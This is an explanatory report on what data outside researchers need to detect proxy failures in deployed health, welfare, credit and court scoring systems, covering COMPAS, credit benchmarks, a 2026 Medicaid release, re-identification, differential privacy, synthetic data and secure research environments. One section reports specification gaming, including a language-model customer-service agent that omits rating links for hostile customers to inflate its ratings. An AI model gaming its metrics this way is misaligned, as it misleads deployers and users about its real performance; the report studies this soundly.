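# Public interest datasets for detecting misalignment in deployed welfare, health, credit and farm systems

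## How a system's target and its goal come apart

Automated decision systems are computer programs that turn past records into scores or recommendations about people, claims or fields. Hospitals use them to choose patients for extra care, welfare agencies to choose claims to investigate, lenders to judge loan applications, and crop insurers to estimate losses. They range from formulas with a few terms to large neural networks. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write that these systems are used in decisions that affect millions of lives, and that developers test most of them for predictive accuracy, but no one is held accountable for whether the decisions do any good.

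An accurate system can still fail to serve the purpose its deployer has in mind, because it works on a number that stands in for that purpose. The deployer is the agency, hospital, lender or insurer that uses the system. AI safety researchers call this kind of mismatch misalignment. Finding it in a system already in use takes data that deployers hold and rarely share, so it matters which data researchers need and on what licence and privacy terms they could have it.

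### Goal, target and proxy

The intended goal is what the deployer wants the system to achieve, such as getting extra nursing to the sickest patients. The target, which machine-learning researchers also call the label, is the recorded quantity that developers train or instruct the system to predict or optimise. The two usually differ because the goal isn't recorded directly. No single column in a hospital database measures sickness, so developers use one that exists, such as yearly spending, as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Similarly, courts use risk tools to predict future crime, but their files record arrests, which Liu and colleagues point out also reflect where police patrol and what people report.

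The meaning of "target" varies between fields. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the goal itself, so anyone reading both health research and machine learning has to check which sense an author intends.

A proxy failure is a case in which doing well on the target does not achieve the intended goal. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) proposed the term in a slightly narrower sense, for the drift that begins once someone rewards or selects on an imperfect measure. They stress that the failure is often partial and need not be intentional. Adebamowo and colleagues also use the term where the gap between target and goal existed from the start, as when a health system uses cost as a measure of need. That wider use suits deployed systems better,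 because a patient who misses out on care is just as badly off whether the gap was there from the start or developed later.

### Ten patients and a perfect model

Suppose a hospital has ten patients, each with the same five chronic conditions. Five of the patients cost $10,000 a year to treat. The other five cost $7,000, perhaps because they live far from the clinic and skip appointments. The hospital wants to give extra nursing to its sickest patients, and offers it to anyone its model predicts will cost more than $8,000. The model predicts every patient's cost to the dollar.

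| Patients | Conditions each | Actual cost | Predicted cost | Extra nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five who see doctors often | 5 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Five who see doctors seldom | 5 | $7,000 | $7,000 | No |

The ten patients have fifty conditions between them and the nursing programme reaches twenty-five, so half the need goes unmet even though the model made no errors.

No accuracy test can reveal this problem, because measures such as average error and correlation compare predicted cost with actual cost, and here the two match. A second hospital could have the same ten costs, but with only one condition for each of the lower-cost patients. The cut-off would work fairly well there, reaching twenty-five of the thirty conditions. Because the two hospitals' cost files would be identical, a researcher could not use them to work out which hospital has the problem.

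A less accurate cost model would work better here than the current one, which already predicts cost perfectly. A cruder model that put the cheaper patients at $8,500 would be wrong by $750 on average, but it would get all ten patients into the programme. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected result on the true objective. Accuracy about cost fails that test here, because moving from the crude model to the perfect one improves the score but drops five sick people from the programme.

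The researcher needs an independent outcome measure, which is a measure of the intended goal that played no part in building or scoring the system. If a nurse examines all ten patients and counts their conditions, the count reveals the failure, because the patients without a place have five conditions each, the same as the patients with one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a real case of this failure in a widely used algorithm that predicted health costs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider bias from a badly measured proxy distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

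It is easy to choose a measure that isn't independent. Suppose the researcher has no nurse and counts the diagnoses in the hospital's own files. Patients who skip appointments receive fewer diagnoses, so the files might list only three of their five conditions. The researcher would then conclude that the cut-off was partly right, because the missed appointments that lowered the costs also lowered the diagnosis count.

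Some goals cannot be measured directly. Liu and colleagues distinguish things nobody can observe, such as a person's true offending, from things that could be measured but are missing from the file for practical reasons, such as detailed health needs. Without a direct measure, an evaluator can still check whether a finding holds across several proxies and under different assumptions about how the proxy relates to the goal. These checks provide weaker evidence than the nurse's count but stronger evidence than the cost file.

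### Specification gaming, gaming by people, and plain error

The hospital's model did what its developers intended, but they chose the wrong thing to predict. In specification gaming, by contrast, a system scores well on its stated objective through behaviour its designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a learning system whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the system raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. The paper attributes the fault to the task description rather than the learning algorithm, which found a high-scoring solution as it should.

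*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. In one experiment, a language model acts as a customer service agent and is told to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. Some simulated customers are friendly and others are belligerent. The experimenters measure gaming by how much more often the model leaves out the link for belligerent customers than for friendly ones.

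Specification gaming is therefore one route to proxy failure. Ratings stand in for good service, and an agent that leaves out the link can raise its average rating without improving the service. The hospital's model reached proxy failure without any gaming. Most scoring systems in hospitals and welfare offices only produce a number, which leaves little room for gaming, but deployers that hand whole conversations or chains of tasks to AI agents have more reason to look for it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, gathered 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning and conclude that today's large models still have the problem and can make it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high score tends to go with real quality early in training, but that this stops being true as further optimisation pushes a model into unfamiliar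 territory, so a proxy that passed inspection once may fail after an update.

People gaming a system is a separate problem, in which the applicant or employee adapts while the system stays the same. When colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat tail in 1902, some residents began breeding rats, as John and colleagues recount. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a modern case from American credit scoring. Scoring models have traditionally treated a card on which someone is only an authorised user like that person's own account. So-called credit repair companies exploit this by adding a customer, for a fee, to a stranger's old and well-kept account. The customer's repayment habits do not change, but by one estimate a single added account lifts 28% of "subprime" borrowers and 35% of "near-prime" borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment.

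Economists call this general pattern Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of the law, only one of which requires an adversary. In the other three, the measure never quite matched the goal, the match fails at extreme values, or the two are correlated but changing one does not change the other.

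Deployers often justify secrecy by saying that people would otherwise game the system, and *Strategic Classification* (2015) singles out credit scoring as a field where this is a major concern. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) replies that people usually cannot easily fake a high-quality proxy, because it is hard to have the proxy without the underlying quality. A decision-maker who wants secrecy should therefore have to explain why the link between the proxy and the quality is unusually fragile. That link is fragile when people can pay for credit history, for example. The argument also assumes that somebody has established the quality of the proxy, and a deployer that has only checked accuracy on the target has not done so.

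Finally, a system can be bad at predicting. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used hospital warning tool for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Unlike the problem with the ten patients, this kind of error can be found just by comparing alerts with recorded sepsis cases, and a better model might fix it.

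### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Every patient in the example had a recorded cost, but in many fields the target is recorded only for cases that someone chose to investigate, treat or approve. Researchers call this problem selective labels. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes past decisions as blinding the researcher to the true outcome in certain cases. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned for trial. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives more examples from laboratory testing, child welfare and financial auditing.

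In a hypothetical example, a welfare agency pays 500 claims in a northern district and 500 in a southern one. In each district, 50 claims (10%) contain an overpayment. Inspectors check 200 northern claims and 50 southern claims at random, and find 20 overpayments in the north and 5 in the south. The agency then records every unchecked claim as correct. Its file now shows overpayments in 4% of northern claims and 1% of southern ones, so a model trained on the file will rate northern claimants as four times as risky as southern ones. Testing the model against the same file will appear to confirm this rating. If the agency uses the model to decide where to send next year's inspectors, the gap in the file will grow.

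The agency meant its target to record overpayments, but filling in the blanks made it record only the overpayments that an inspector happened to find. Medical data have the same weakness. Adebamowo and colleagues warn that a negative label for an untested patient may mean only that nobody ran the test.

A researcher who knows which claims the inspectors checked can correct the distortion in this example, since 20 out of 200 and 5 out of 50 are both 10%. This works only because the inspectors chose claims at random, and real inspectors follow hunches. If the southern team had chosen claims that looked suspicious and found 15 overpayments in its 50 checks, the estimated southern rate would be 30%, three times the true rate.

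Statisticians can sometimes correct for such choices, but only by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact answers mainly by assuming that, among cases that look alike on file, the choice of which outcomes to observe did not depend on the outcomes. It also assumes that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The main assumption can fail if a judge or an inspector notices things that aren't in the file, and no one could detect this failure from the file.

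A random audit sample avoids this problem. The agency picks cases by chance and checks each one fully, regardless of the system's output. A draw of 400 claims from the 1,000 would contain roughly 200 from each district and about 20 overpayments in each, so the false gap would disappear. But a draw of 100 would contain only about five overpayments from each district, and chance could easily make that three from one and seven from the other. Full checks also take up staff time and intrude on people who did nothing to prompt them. Random samples cost even more in lending, because a bank can find out how rejected applicants would have repaid only by lending to some of them.

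### The decision record and the terms of access

To look for any of these faults, a researcher needs a complete record of each decision: the inputs the system received, the score it produced, the action staff took, the recorded target, an independent outcome, the person's group membership (ethnicity or district, say) and the version of the system in use that day. The score and the action need separate entries because staff often ignore the system's advice. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which caseworkers mostly disregarded a tool's suggestions about which employment programme would suit a jobseeker. The record also needs notes on its labels. Under the consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), people who document a dataset should explain who decided on the labels and how they came about, and flag any that rest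 on a proxy.

An outside researcher is anyone who studies a deployed system without working for its deployer or vendor, even as a consultant. Examples include university teams, journalists and campaign groups. They usually receive data under a licence that sets out who may use the records and for what purpose, whether they may combine the records with other data or pass them on, and what they may publish. Review bodies in health research can write such limits into a data use agreement, as Adebamowo and colleagues note. Even with a licence, a deployer can share only what privacy law allows, and the permission people gave when they provided their details may not cover a new use.

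Liu and colleagues observe that vendors rarely disclose their inputs or methods, citing trade secrets, and that privacy often prevents the release of individual records. People who want outside scrutiny disagree about how to respond. Some want deployers to publish datasets that anyone can download, so that no one controls which researchers use them or what they study. Others would leave the records with their holder and let outsiders submit tests to run there, which protects the people in the files but lets the holder control access. Still others expect deployers to withhold the most important information, and would rather gather evidence without their help, from court files, freedom-of-information requests, test applications and the people the decisions affect.

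## The case for publishing data that anyone can download

Supporters of open data want deployers to publish record-level data, with one row for each person or application, for anyone to download. Their main argument is that others can then check a researcher's findings. The vendor or a rival academic can rerun the analysis on the same rows, and if they get a different answer, everyone can see whether the cause is a mistake or a different definition. Downloads are free, so a student has the same access as a large research group. Researchers also don't need permission from the body under study, so it can't refuse them access or block an awkward question.

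The best-known example, from the criminal courts, supports most of this argument, although the data became public through a records request rather than a deployer's decision to publish it.

### ProPublica's COMPAS file

COMPAS is a risk tool that the company Northpointe, now Equivant, sold to American courts. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. Before 2016, outsiders knew little about whether such tools treated racial groups alike. Sarah Desmarais and a colleague reviewed 19 of them and found that the validity of many had been checked in only one or two American studies, often run by the people who built the tool. Desmarais told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that "the data do not exist" when asked about studies of racial bias.

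ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its journalists assembled their data. They chose Broward County, where judges used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the county sheriff's office answered a public records request with scores for all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. It then matched the two sources by name and date of birth to see who had a new arrest within two years. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

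ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Its counts for the two largest groups give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

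ProPublica concluded from the error rates in the two middle rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. It published the data with the story, and Northpointe used them to reply. The company pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of another arrest in both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same file to show that both sides had their numbers right. Let *p* be the share of a group arrested again. Let PPV be the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct, FNR the share of re-arrested people whom the tool rated low risk, and FPR the share of people with no new arrest whom it rated higher risk. These four numbers always satisfy

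FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. Its false positive rate is then 42% in a group where 51% of people are rearrested, and 26% in a group where 39% are. If the groups have different rearrest rates and the tool makes some errors, no adjustment can equalise all three measures.

The choice between the measures therefore depends on how courts use the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which higher-risk defendants get the longest allowed penalty and everyone else gets the shortest. If the two penalties were twelve months apart, then at ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who were not arrested again would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

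This exchange is good evidence for open data. A newspaper, a company and an academic with different interests analyzed the same records, and within about a year the debate had shifted from whose numbers were right to which kind of fairness courts should want.

### Errors in the file and a problem with its label

A basic error in the file took longer to spot. ProPublica's criminal records ran to 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 had two full years of records after their assessment. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the assessment dates and found that ProPublica had dropped people assessed after that date who had no new arrest but kept those who did. This left 998 extra people in the two-year file, all with a new arrest. Removing them lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

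ProPublica's main finding still held. The false positive rate uses only people with no new arrest, and the error had added none of them, so that rate did not change. The false negative rate barely changed. But anyone who had used the file to estimate how common re-arrest was, or how often a higher-risk rating proved correct, got the wrong number. Anyone could have checked the file, but hardly anyone did for three years. By then it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness, and Barenstein notes that most researchers had used it as it was.

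The label is a more serious problem because nobody can correct it using the file alone. It counts arrests rather than crimes, and Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that the file's records of earlier offences have the same weakness. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, the arrest rates in the table are distorted, and so are the error rates that depend on them. An algorithm could therefore have equal error rates in this file and still treat people unequally.

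The file also lacks several risk factors that COMPAS uses, and it doesn't clearly show which defendants the court detained, so researchers can't tell how far judges followed the scores. It does include the score that a deployed system gave each person, which is rare. Researchers can use the file to find a mismatch between scores and arrests, but they can't tell whether arrest was the wrong target because the file has no independent outcome measure.

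Some researchers have suggested that people stop using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods, since results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms of the dataset but still uses it, to compare its new method with results from an earlier paper. This is reasonable for one paper, but when many do the same, a flawed dataset stays in use.

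### Benchmarks with no deployed system in them

Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted the datasets they used. Adult was the most common with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35. The Taiwan credit card file had 11. All four are easy to download, but apart from COMPAS they contain very little information about any system in use.

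| Dataset | People in it | System's score | Deployer's decision | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Florida defendants, 2013–14 | Yes | Not clearly recorded | New arrest |
| German Credit | Borrowers at one bank, 1973–75 | No | All approved | Paid every instalment on time or not |
| Adult | US survey respondents, 1994 | No | None | Income above $50,000 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Borrowers, contest of 2011 | No | No | Serious late payment within two years |
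| Taiwan Default | Credit card clients, 2005 | No | Amount of credit only | Default |

The Adult dataset comes from a US census survey, and the usual task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. No agency or lender made that prediction about these people, so the dataset cannot be used to find failures in a deployed system. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and moving it changes measures of accuracy and fairness a lot.

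German Credit comes from a real bank, but all 1,000 people in it got their loans, so the file can't show whether the bank turned away applicants who would have repaid. Its compilers also included extra bad loans to balance the two outcomes, so its 30% default rate is higher than the bank's own. For years, the documentation was wrong about how the file recorded sex and marital status. One code covered single men as well as women who were married, divorced or separated, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from the file. Fabris and colleagues found papers that used it to compare men and women even after a corrected version appeared in 2019.

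Give Me Some Credit began as a prediction contest with a $5,000 prize pool. KDnuggets' *Give Me Some Credit* (2011) announced data on 250,000 borrowers and asked entrants to predict who would get into financial distress within two years. The columns in Grin's *credit* (2023), a copy prepared for comparing algorithms, include age, use of existing credit and past late payments, among others. Researchers can use this data to build a new scoring model, but they can't use it to see what an existing model did, because the columns don't include any lender's scores or refusals.

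The Taiwan file comes closest to recording a decision. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), it gives the amount of credit for each of 30,000 clients, along with their sex, education, six months of payments and whether they defaulted. A researcher could check whether men and women with similar payment records had different limits, but a difference would be hard to interpret because the amount includes credit for family members and the bank may have set it before the six months on file. The licence lets anyone share and adapt the data for any purpose if they credit the source, but the file has no score and no refused applicants.

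These files remain useful for comparing algorithms on the same rows. For example, *findr* (2026) proposes a transparent credit model and tests it on eight public datasets, including a corrected German Credit, the Taiwan file and Give Me Some Credit. These tests show how the new model behaves on data about past borrowers, but they aren't evidence of how any bank's current model affects its applicants.

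### The 2026 Medicaid release

In February 2026 the US government published a much larger and more recent file, on spending by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) catalogue says the file covers 2018 to 2024, with spending "aggregated by billing or servicing provider, HCPCS code, and month". HCPCS codes identify medical procedures and services. HFMA's *DOGE releases (then removes) Medicaid billing data to expand fraud oversight (updated)* (2026) reports more than 227 million rows and about 1.8 million provider numbers.

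*What Newly Released Medicaid Data Do and Don't Tell Us* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, describes a file of Medicaid billing data released by the US Department of Government Efficiency. Each row identifies who billed, who provided the service, the procedure and the month, and gives the number of patients, the number of claims and the total paid. The Department wanted outside analysts to look for suspicious billing, and said the data would have made it easy to detect a large autism-diagnosis fraud in Minnesota. The file covers billing patterns best. For example, anyone can see when a small clinic's claims suddenly rise tenfold and ask why.

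But unusual billing often has an innocent explanation. In the government's example, ten of the twenty largest "providers" are state or local agencies that also run part of the programme. One code for personal care covers anything from fifteen minutes to a whole day, while psychotherapy has separate codes for different lengths of visit. KFF adds that in the 2024 source data, total spending figures for these services were unusable for six states and of serious concern for another sixteen. It was unclear how the government had dealt with these problems. AcademyHealth, a society of health researchers, also doubts that people can use the data effectively to find waste and fraud.

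The file has no patient rows and no diagnoses, which rules out most tests for proxy failure. As with the two hospitals' cost files in the earlier example, two clinics with the same totals would look identical even if one had much sicker patients. Suppose a state adopted a program to decide how many hours of home care each person gets. The file could show that billing for home care fell afterwards, but not whether the people who lost hours were the ones who needed them, because it doesn't track individuals or record what the program recommended. Counting people is also difficult, since a patient who visits two providers appears in the totals of both.

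The government also left out rows with fewer than 12 claims. This makes patients harder to identify, but it hides many of the services that small practices provide only occasionally.

By 4 March the file was offline, and the department said only that it was "temporarily unavailable while we make improvements". A copy on a platform for sharing AI models and data also disappeared. This weakens the claim that open data frees researchers from the publisher. In April the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme federally, listed provider spending data among its open releases in its *Notice of Public Data Asset Release* (2026). It said it had applied techniques to limit disclosure and judged the data fit for publication. In July, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *CMS* (2026), the agency announced two more Medicaid files, including one that breaks spending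 down by drug. That file would partly fill one of the gaps KFF had found, but it would still hold totals for each provider rather than patient records.

### Putting names back on records

Agencies publish totals partly because deleting names doesn't make a patient's record anonymous. In the 1990s a Massachusetts state agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees with the names removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and compared it with the hospital records by date of birth, sex and postcode. Only one hospital record matched the state's governor, William Weld. Sweeney later estimated that these three details single out 87% of Americans, although Philippe Golle recalculated the figure in 2006 as 63%.

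A second attack needed no such details. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings, without names, from nearly 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates could pick out the subscriber's record 99% of the time, even if two of those ratings were wrong. They then linked two subscribers to reviews on a public film website.

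Defenders of data sharing have replied that such attacks show less than people think. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones argued in 2012 that Governor Weld was an unusual target because he had collapsed in public and his hospital visit was in the news. The voter list also left out many Cambridge adults, so an attacker could rarely be sure that only one person matched an ordinary patient's record. American rules on health data have since restricted full birth dates and postcodes in files that count as de-identified. Khaled El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 known attacks in 2011 and found that only two involved data prepared to existing standards. One of those two was on health records, and it correctly identified about 0.013% of them.

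These replies are persuasive for files with a few coarse columns, but less so for the files an auditor would want, where each person may have hundreds of entries that together are as distinctive as a list of film ratings. The standard protection is to delete or blur details such as exact dates and districts, but a researcher may need those details to find out who was investigated and when. Fabris and colleagues call re-identifying the defendants in the COMPAS file trivial, because it lists race and criminal history alongside obvious identifiers. The criminal records were already public, but ProPublica's file combined them with the risk scores in one download.

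### Adding noise to published counts

Differential privacy is an attempt to replace guesses about attackers with a mathematical guarantee. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record, and a procedure M that publishes something from either of them with some randomness added. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

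Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In other words, no result becomes much more or less likely because one person is in the data. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. The guarantee holds whatever else an attacker knows.

Suppose a welfare agency finds 20 overpayments in one neighbourhood and wants to publish the count with ε = 0.5. One person can change the count by at most one, so the agency adds a random number drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero, with a scale of 1/ε = 2. If it draws +2, it publishes 22. Without one of the 20 people, the true count would be 19, and the agency would need to draw +3 to publish 22. A draw of +2 is about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as likely as +3, so the published number is only weak evidence about whether that person is among the 20.

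This method makes the counts less accurate. With these settings, a published count has about an 8% chance of being off by more than five. An error of five would hardly matter for a city with 2,000 overpayments, but it could turn a neighbourhood's 3 into 8 or a negative number. The privacy loss also adds up across counts. If the same person could affect ten such counts, the combined ε would be 5, which is a much weaker guarantee because e^5 is about 148. Audits that compare many small groups need many small counts, which this method handles worst.

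### Artificial records

Totals aren't enough for a researcher who wants to run a new test on individual rows. Synthetic data are artificial records generated to resemble the statistics of real ones, and a deployer can publish them in place of the originals, as the team behind the health-cost study did. One common way to make them is sequential synthesis, which builds the file one column at a time. The free software package synthpop works like this, and the ten patients from the earlier example show the steps:

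1. The program fills the first column, say how often each patient sees a doctor, by drawing values at random from the real column. It might draw six patients who go often and four who go seldom.
2. It fits a model to the real records that predicts the second column, yearly cost, from the first. By default this is a decision tree, which sorts records into groups by asking yes-or-no questions. Here it finds one group that costs $10,000 and another that costs $7,000.
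3. For each artificial patient, it finds the matching group and copies the cost of a randomly chosen real patient in it.
4. It then predicts the third column, number of conditions, from the first two and fills it in the same way. It continues until every column is full.

In a table this small, each artificial row would look just like some real patient's. With dozens of columns, the values in a row come from many different people, so the whole row usually doesn't match any real person.

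The file can keep only the relationships that its maker's models captured. If the maker had the program fill in cost without using doctor visits, patients who seldom visit a doctor would cost $10,000 about half the time. A researcher would see no link between few visits and low costs, and might conclude that cost was a fair proxy for need. Makers are seldom that careless, but with hundreds of columns they have to simplify somewhere, and they have to guess which relationships matter before anyone has looked for the failure. For example, a decision tree that requires a minimum number of records in each group will merge a small minority with similar records and blur any pattern specific to that minority.

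### A reversed result in Rotterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports persuaded the city to hand over the model. The city refused to release the training records, but then accidentally included them in the code behind charts it sent to the journalists. The journalists also made a synthetic version of the records so they could run the same tests on both.

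One test compared the women and men in each file without changing the data. The other set the gender in every row to male, then to female, and compared the model's two scores for that row.

| Test | Real training records | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Compare women and men as they are | Women flagged more often | Men flagged slightly more often |
| Change only the recorded gender | Being a woman raises the score | Being a woman raises the score |

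Lighthouse Reports calculated from the real records that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Someone who had only the synthetic file and ran the simpler test would have concluded that the model slightly disadvantaged men.

The average scores suggest how this happened. Changing only a real person's gender from male to female raised their score by almost 0.02 on average, yet real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men on average. Women in the file must have had other traits that lowered their scores and cancelled about half the penalty. The journalists suggest better Dutch as one possibility. In the synthetic file, such traits outweighed the penalty, so the mix of traits among men and women had probably changed.

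The journalists had used a Gaussian copula, a different technique from synthpop's. It reproduces the spread of each column separately, then links the columns through correlations between pairs, as if they all followed a joint bell curve. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs, which make more than 49,000 pairs, and it added up the outputs of 500 decision trees, each of which could apply up to nine tests to a person. Its scores therefore depend on combinations of traits that correlations between pairs don't capture, and Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the synthetic data reproduced even some of those correlations imperfectly. The synthetic file's overall quality score of 85.58% did not indicate that the gender comparison would reverse.

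The second test still worked because it depends more on how the model reacts to a single change than on whether the file has a realistic mix of people. But it requires a copy of the model, which people who download a dataset rarely have. A synthetic file also copies the gaps in its source. Rotterdam's training records included only 52 people under 27, while a representative file of that size would have had about 880. No method of synthesis can fill in what the missing young people were like.

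One response is to test synthetic data before anyone relies on it. Mahato and Dhungana (2026), in *ProxyGuard*, argue that the usual measures of synthetic data don't by themselves show that a file supports a particular decision about the real population. They also worry that someone who generates many files and keeps the best-looking one may have been lucky. In their procedure, researchers decide in advance what a model built on the synthetic data must get right and how much error they will accept, then check the model against real records that nobody used to make or choose the file. A pass covers only the claims they registered beforehand, so a file approved for predicting defaults could still give wrong answers about differences between women and men. The check also needs real records, so a deployer that publishes only synthetic ones must run the check itself or let an outsider run it on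 the originals.

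## The case for keeping records with their holder and letting outsiders run tests

Data-protection authorities, hospitals and statistical agencies tend to prefer keeping records where they are and having researchers come to them. The records most useful for an audit are often the most sensitive, and blurred or synthetic copies can hide a failure. The EU's new regulation on health data also favours bringing questions to the data over transferring the data, according to heise online's *European Health Data Space enters into force*.

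In a secure research environment, approved users work on real records inside a protected computer system and can take out only results that staff have checked. In remote execution, researchers send code to the record holder, who runs it and returns only aggregate results, so the researchers never see the records.

### Working on the real records

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a large environment of this kind, the Secure Research Service. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025), from a programme that funds research on government records, puts its size at over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 800 live projects and 142 datasets. To use Ministry of Justice records there, for example, a researcher goes through these steps:

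1. They apply for accreditation under the Digital Economy Act 2017.
2. They submit the project to both the ministry and the ONS for approval.
3. They receive access to records in which a code has replaced each person's name, so they can follow one person across several files without learning who it is.
4. They log in from a safe room or over an approved connection. They can analyse individual rows but can't copy them out.
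5. They ask to take out particular tables or text. ONS staff check that each item fits the project's aims and keeps people's details confidential, as ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* explains.

Being able to look at the rows is a big advantage. Barenstein found the error in the COMPAS file by plotting assessment dates, and a user of a secure environment could do the same. They might also notice that one office leaves a field blank or records refusals under two different codes.

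### Sending code to the records

OpenSAFELY is a remote execution platform built by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford. It covers family-doctor records for tens of millions of patients in England. The process, as OpenSAFELY documents it, goes like this:

1. Once the project has approval, the researcher writes code and tests it on dummy data, which are made-up rows with the same columns as the real records.
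2. They post the code on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bennett Institute (2025) makes this a condition of running it.
3. They submit the code as a job, and it runs on the real records inside the data holders' own systems.
4. They view the resulting tables and graphs in a secure viewer and request the release of the ones they need.
5. Trained checkers review the request and release what they approve. A public log shows who ran code on the records and when.

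The dummy data don't need realistic statistics, because researchers use them only to check whether their code works. The final numbers come from real patients' records, so the problem that reversed the Rotterdam result doesn't arise.

However, the researcher can't see what is in the columns. If half of an agency's offices enter the date of the letter under "date of decision", the code will run without an error and produce a wrong result. A careful researcher would ask for simple counts and date ranges before writing the real test.

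A deployer can do all this without a permanent platform. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how Amsterdam's officials ran journalists' code on scored welfare records that the officials could not legally share.

### Checking what leaves

Totals can still give people away. Suppose a hospital's model rated 681 patients as having low need, and a researcher counts how many of them had an emergency admission within a year. The left-hand columns show the true counts and the right-hand columns show what the researcher could take away:

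| Group | Rated low need | Later admitted | Rated low need (released) | Later admitted (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 402 | 32 | 400 | 30 |
| B | 248 | 21 | 250 | 20 |
| C | 31 | 6 | 30 | Redacted |
| All | 681 | 59 | 680 | 50 |

The example follows OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, which requires researchers to redact or combine any statistic that describes seven or fewer patients. This rule, called small-cell suppression, removes the 6 in group C. Anyone could still recover the 6 by subtracting 32 and 21 from 59, so the researcher recalculates the total without it, and also rounds every count to the nearest five.

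Rounding counts helps protect against someone identifying a person by comparing tables. OpenSAFELY's *"Safe Outputs" and requesting release of files from the Level 4 Server* gives an example in which one table shows 20 people aged 21 to 30, 8 of whom have heart disease, and another shows 19 men of that age, 7 of whom have it. Subtracting one table from the other shows that the age group includes only one woman and that she has heart disease. After rounding, both tables would show 20 people, so subtraction would no longer reveal her.

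OpenSAFELY originally redacted counts of five or fewer. According to its *Updated disclosure control guidance*, it raised the limit because, under that rule, a count rounded to 5 could only have been a 6 or a 7. Among other organisations, ten is a common threshold, and five and twenty are also popular. Ritchie, in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, considers all of these entirely subjective and calls the right threshold an unsolved problem.

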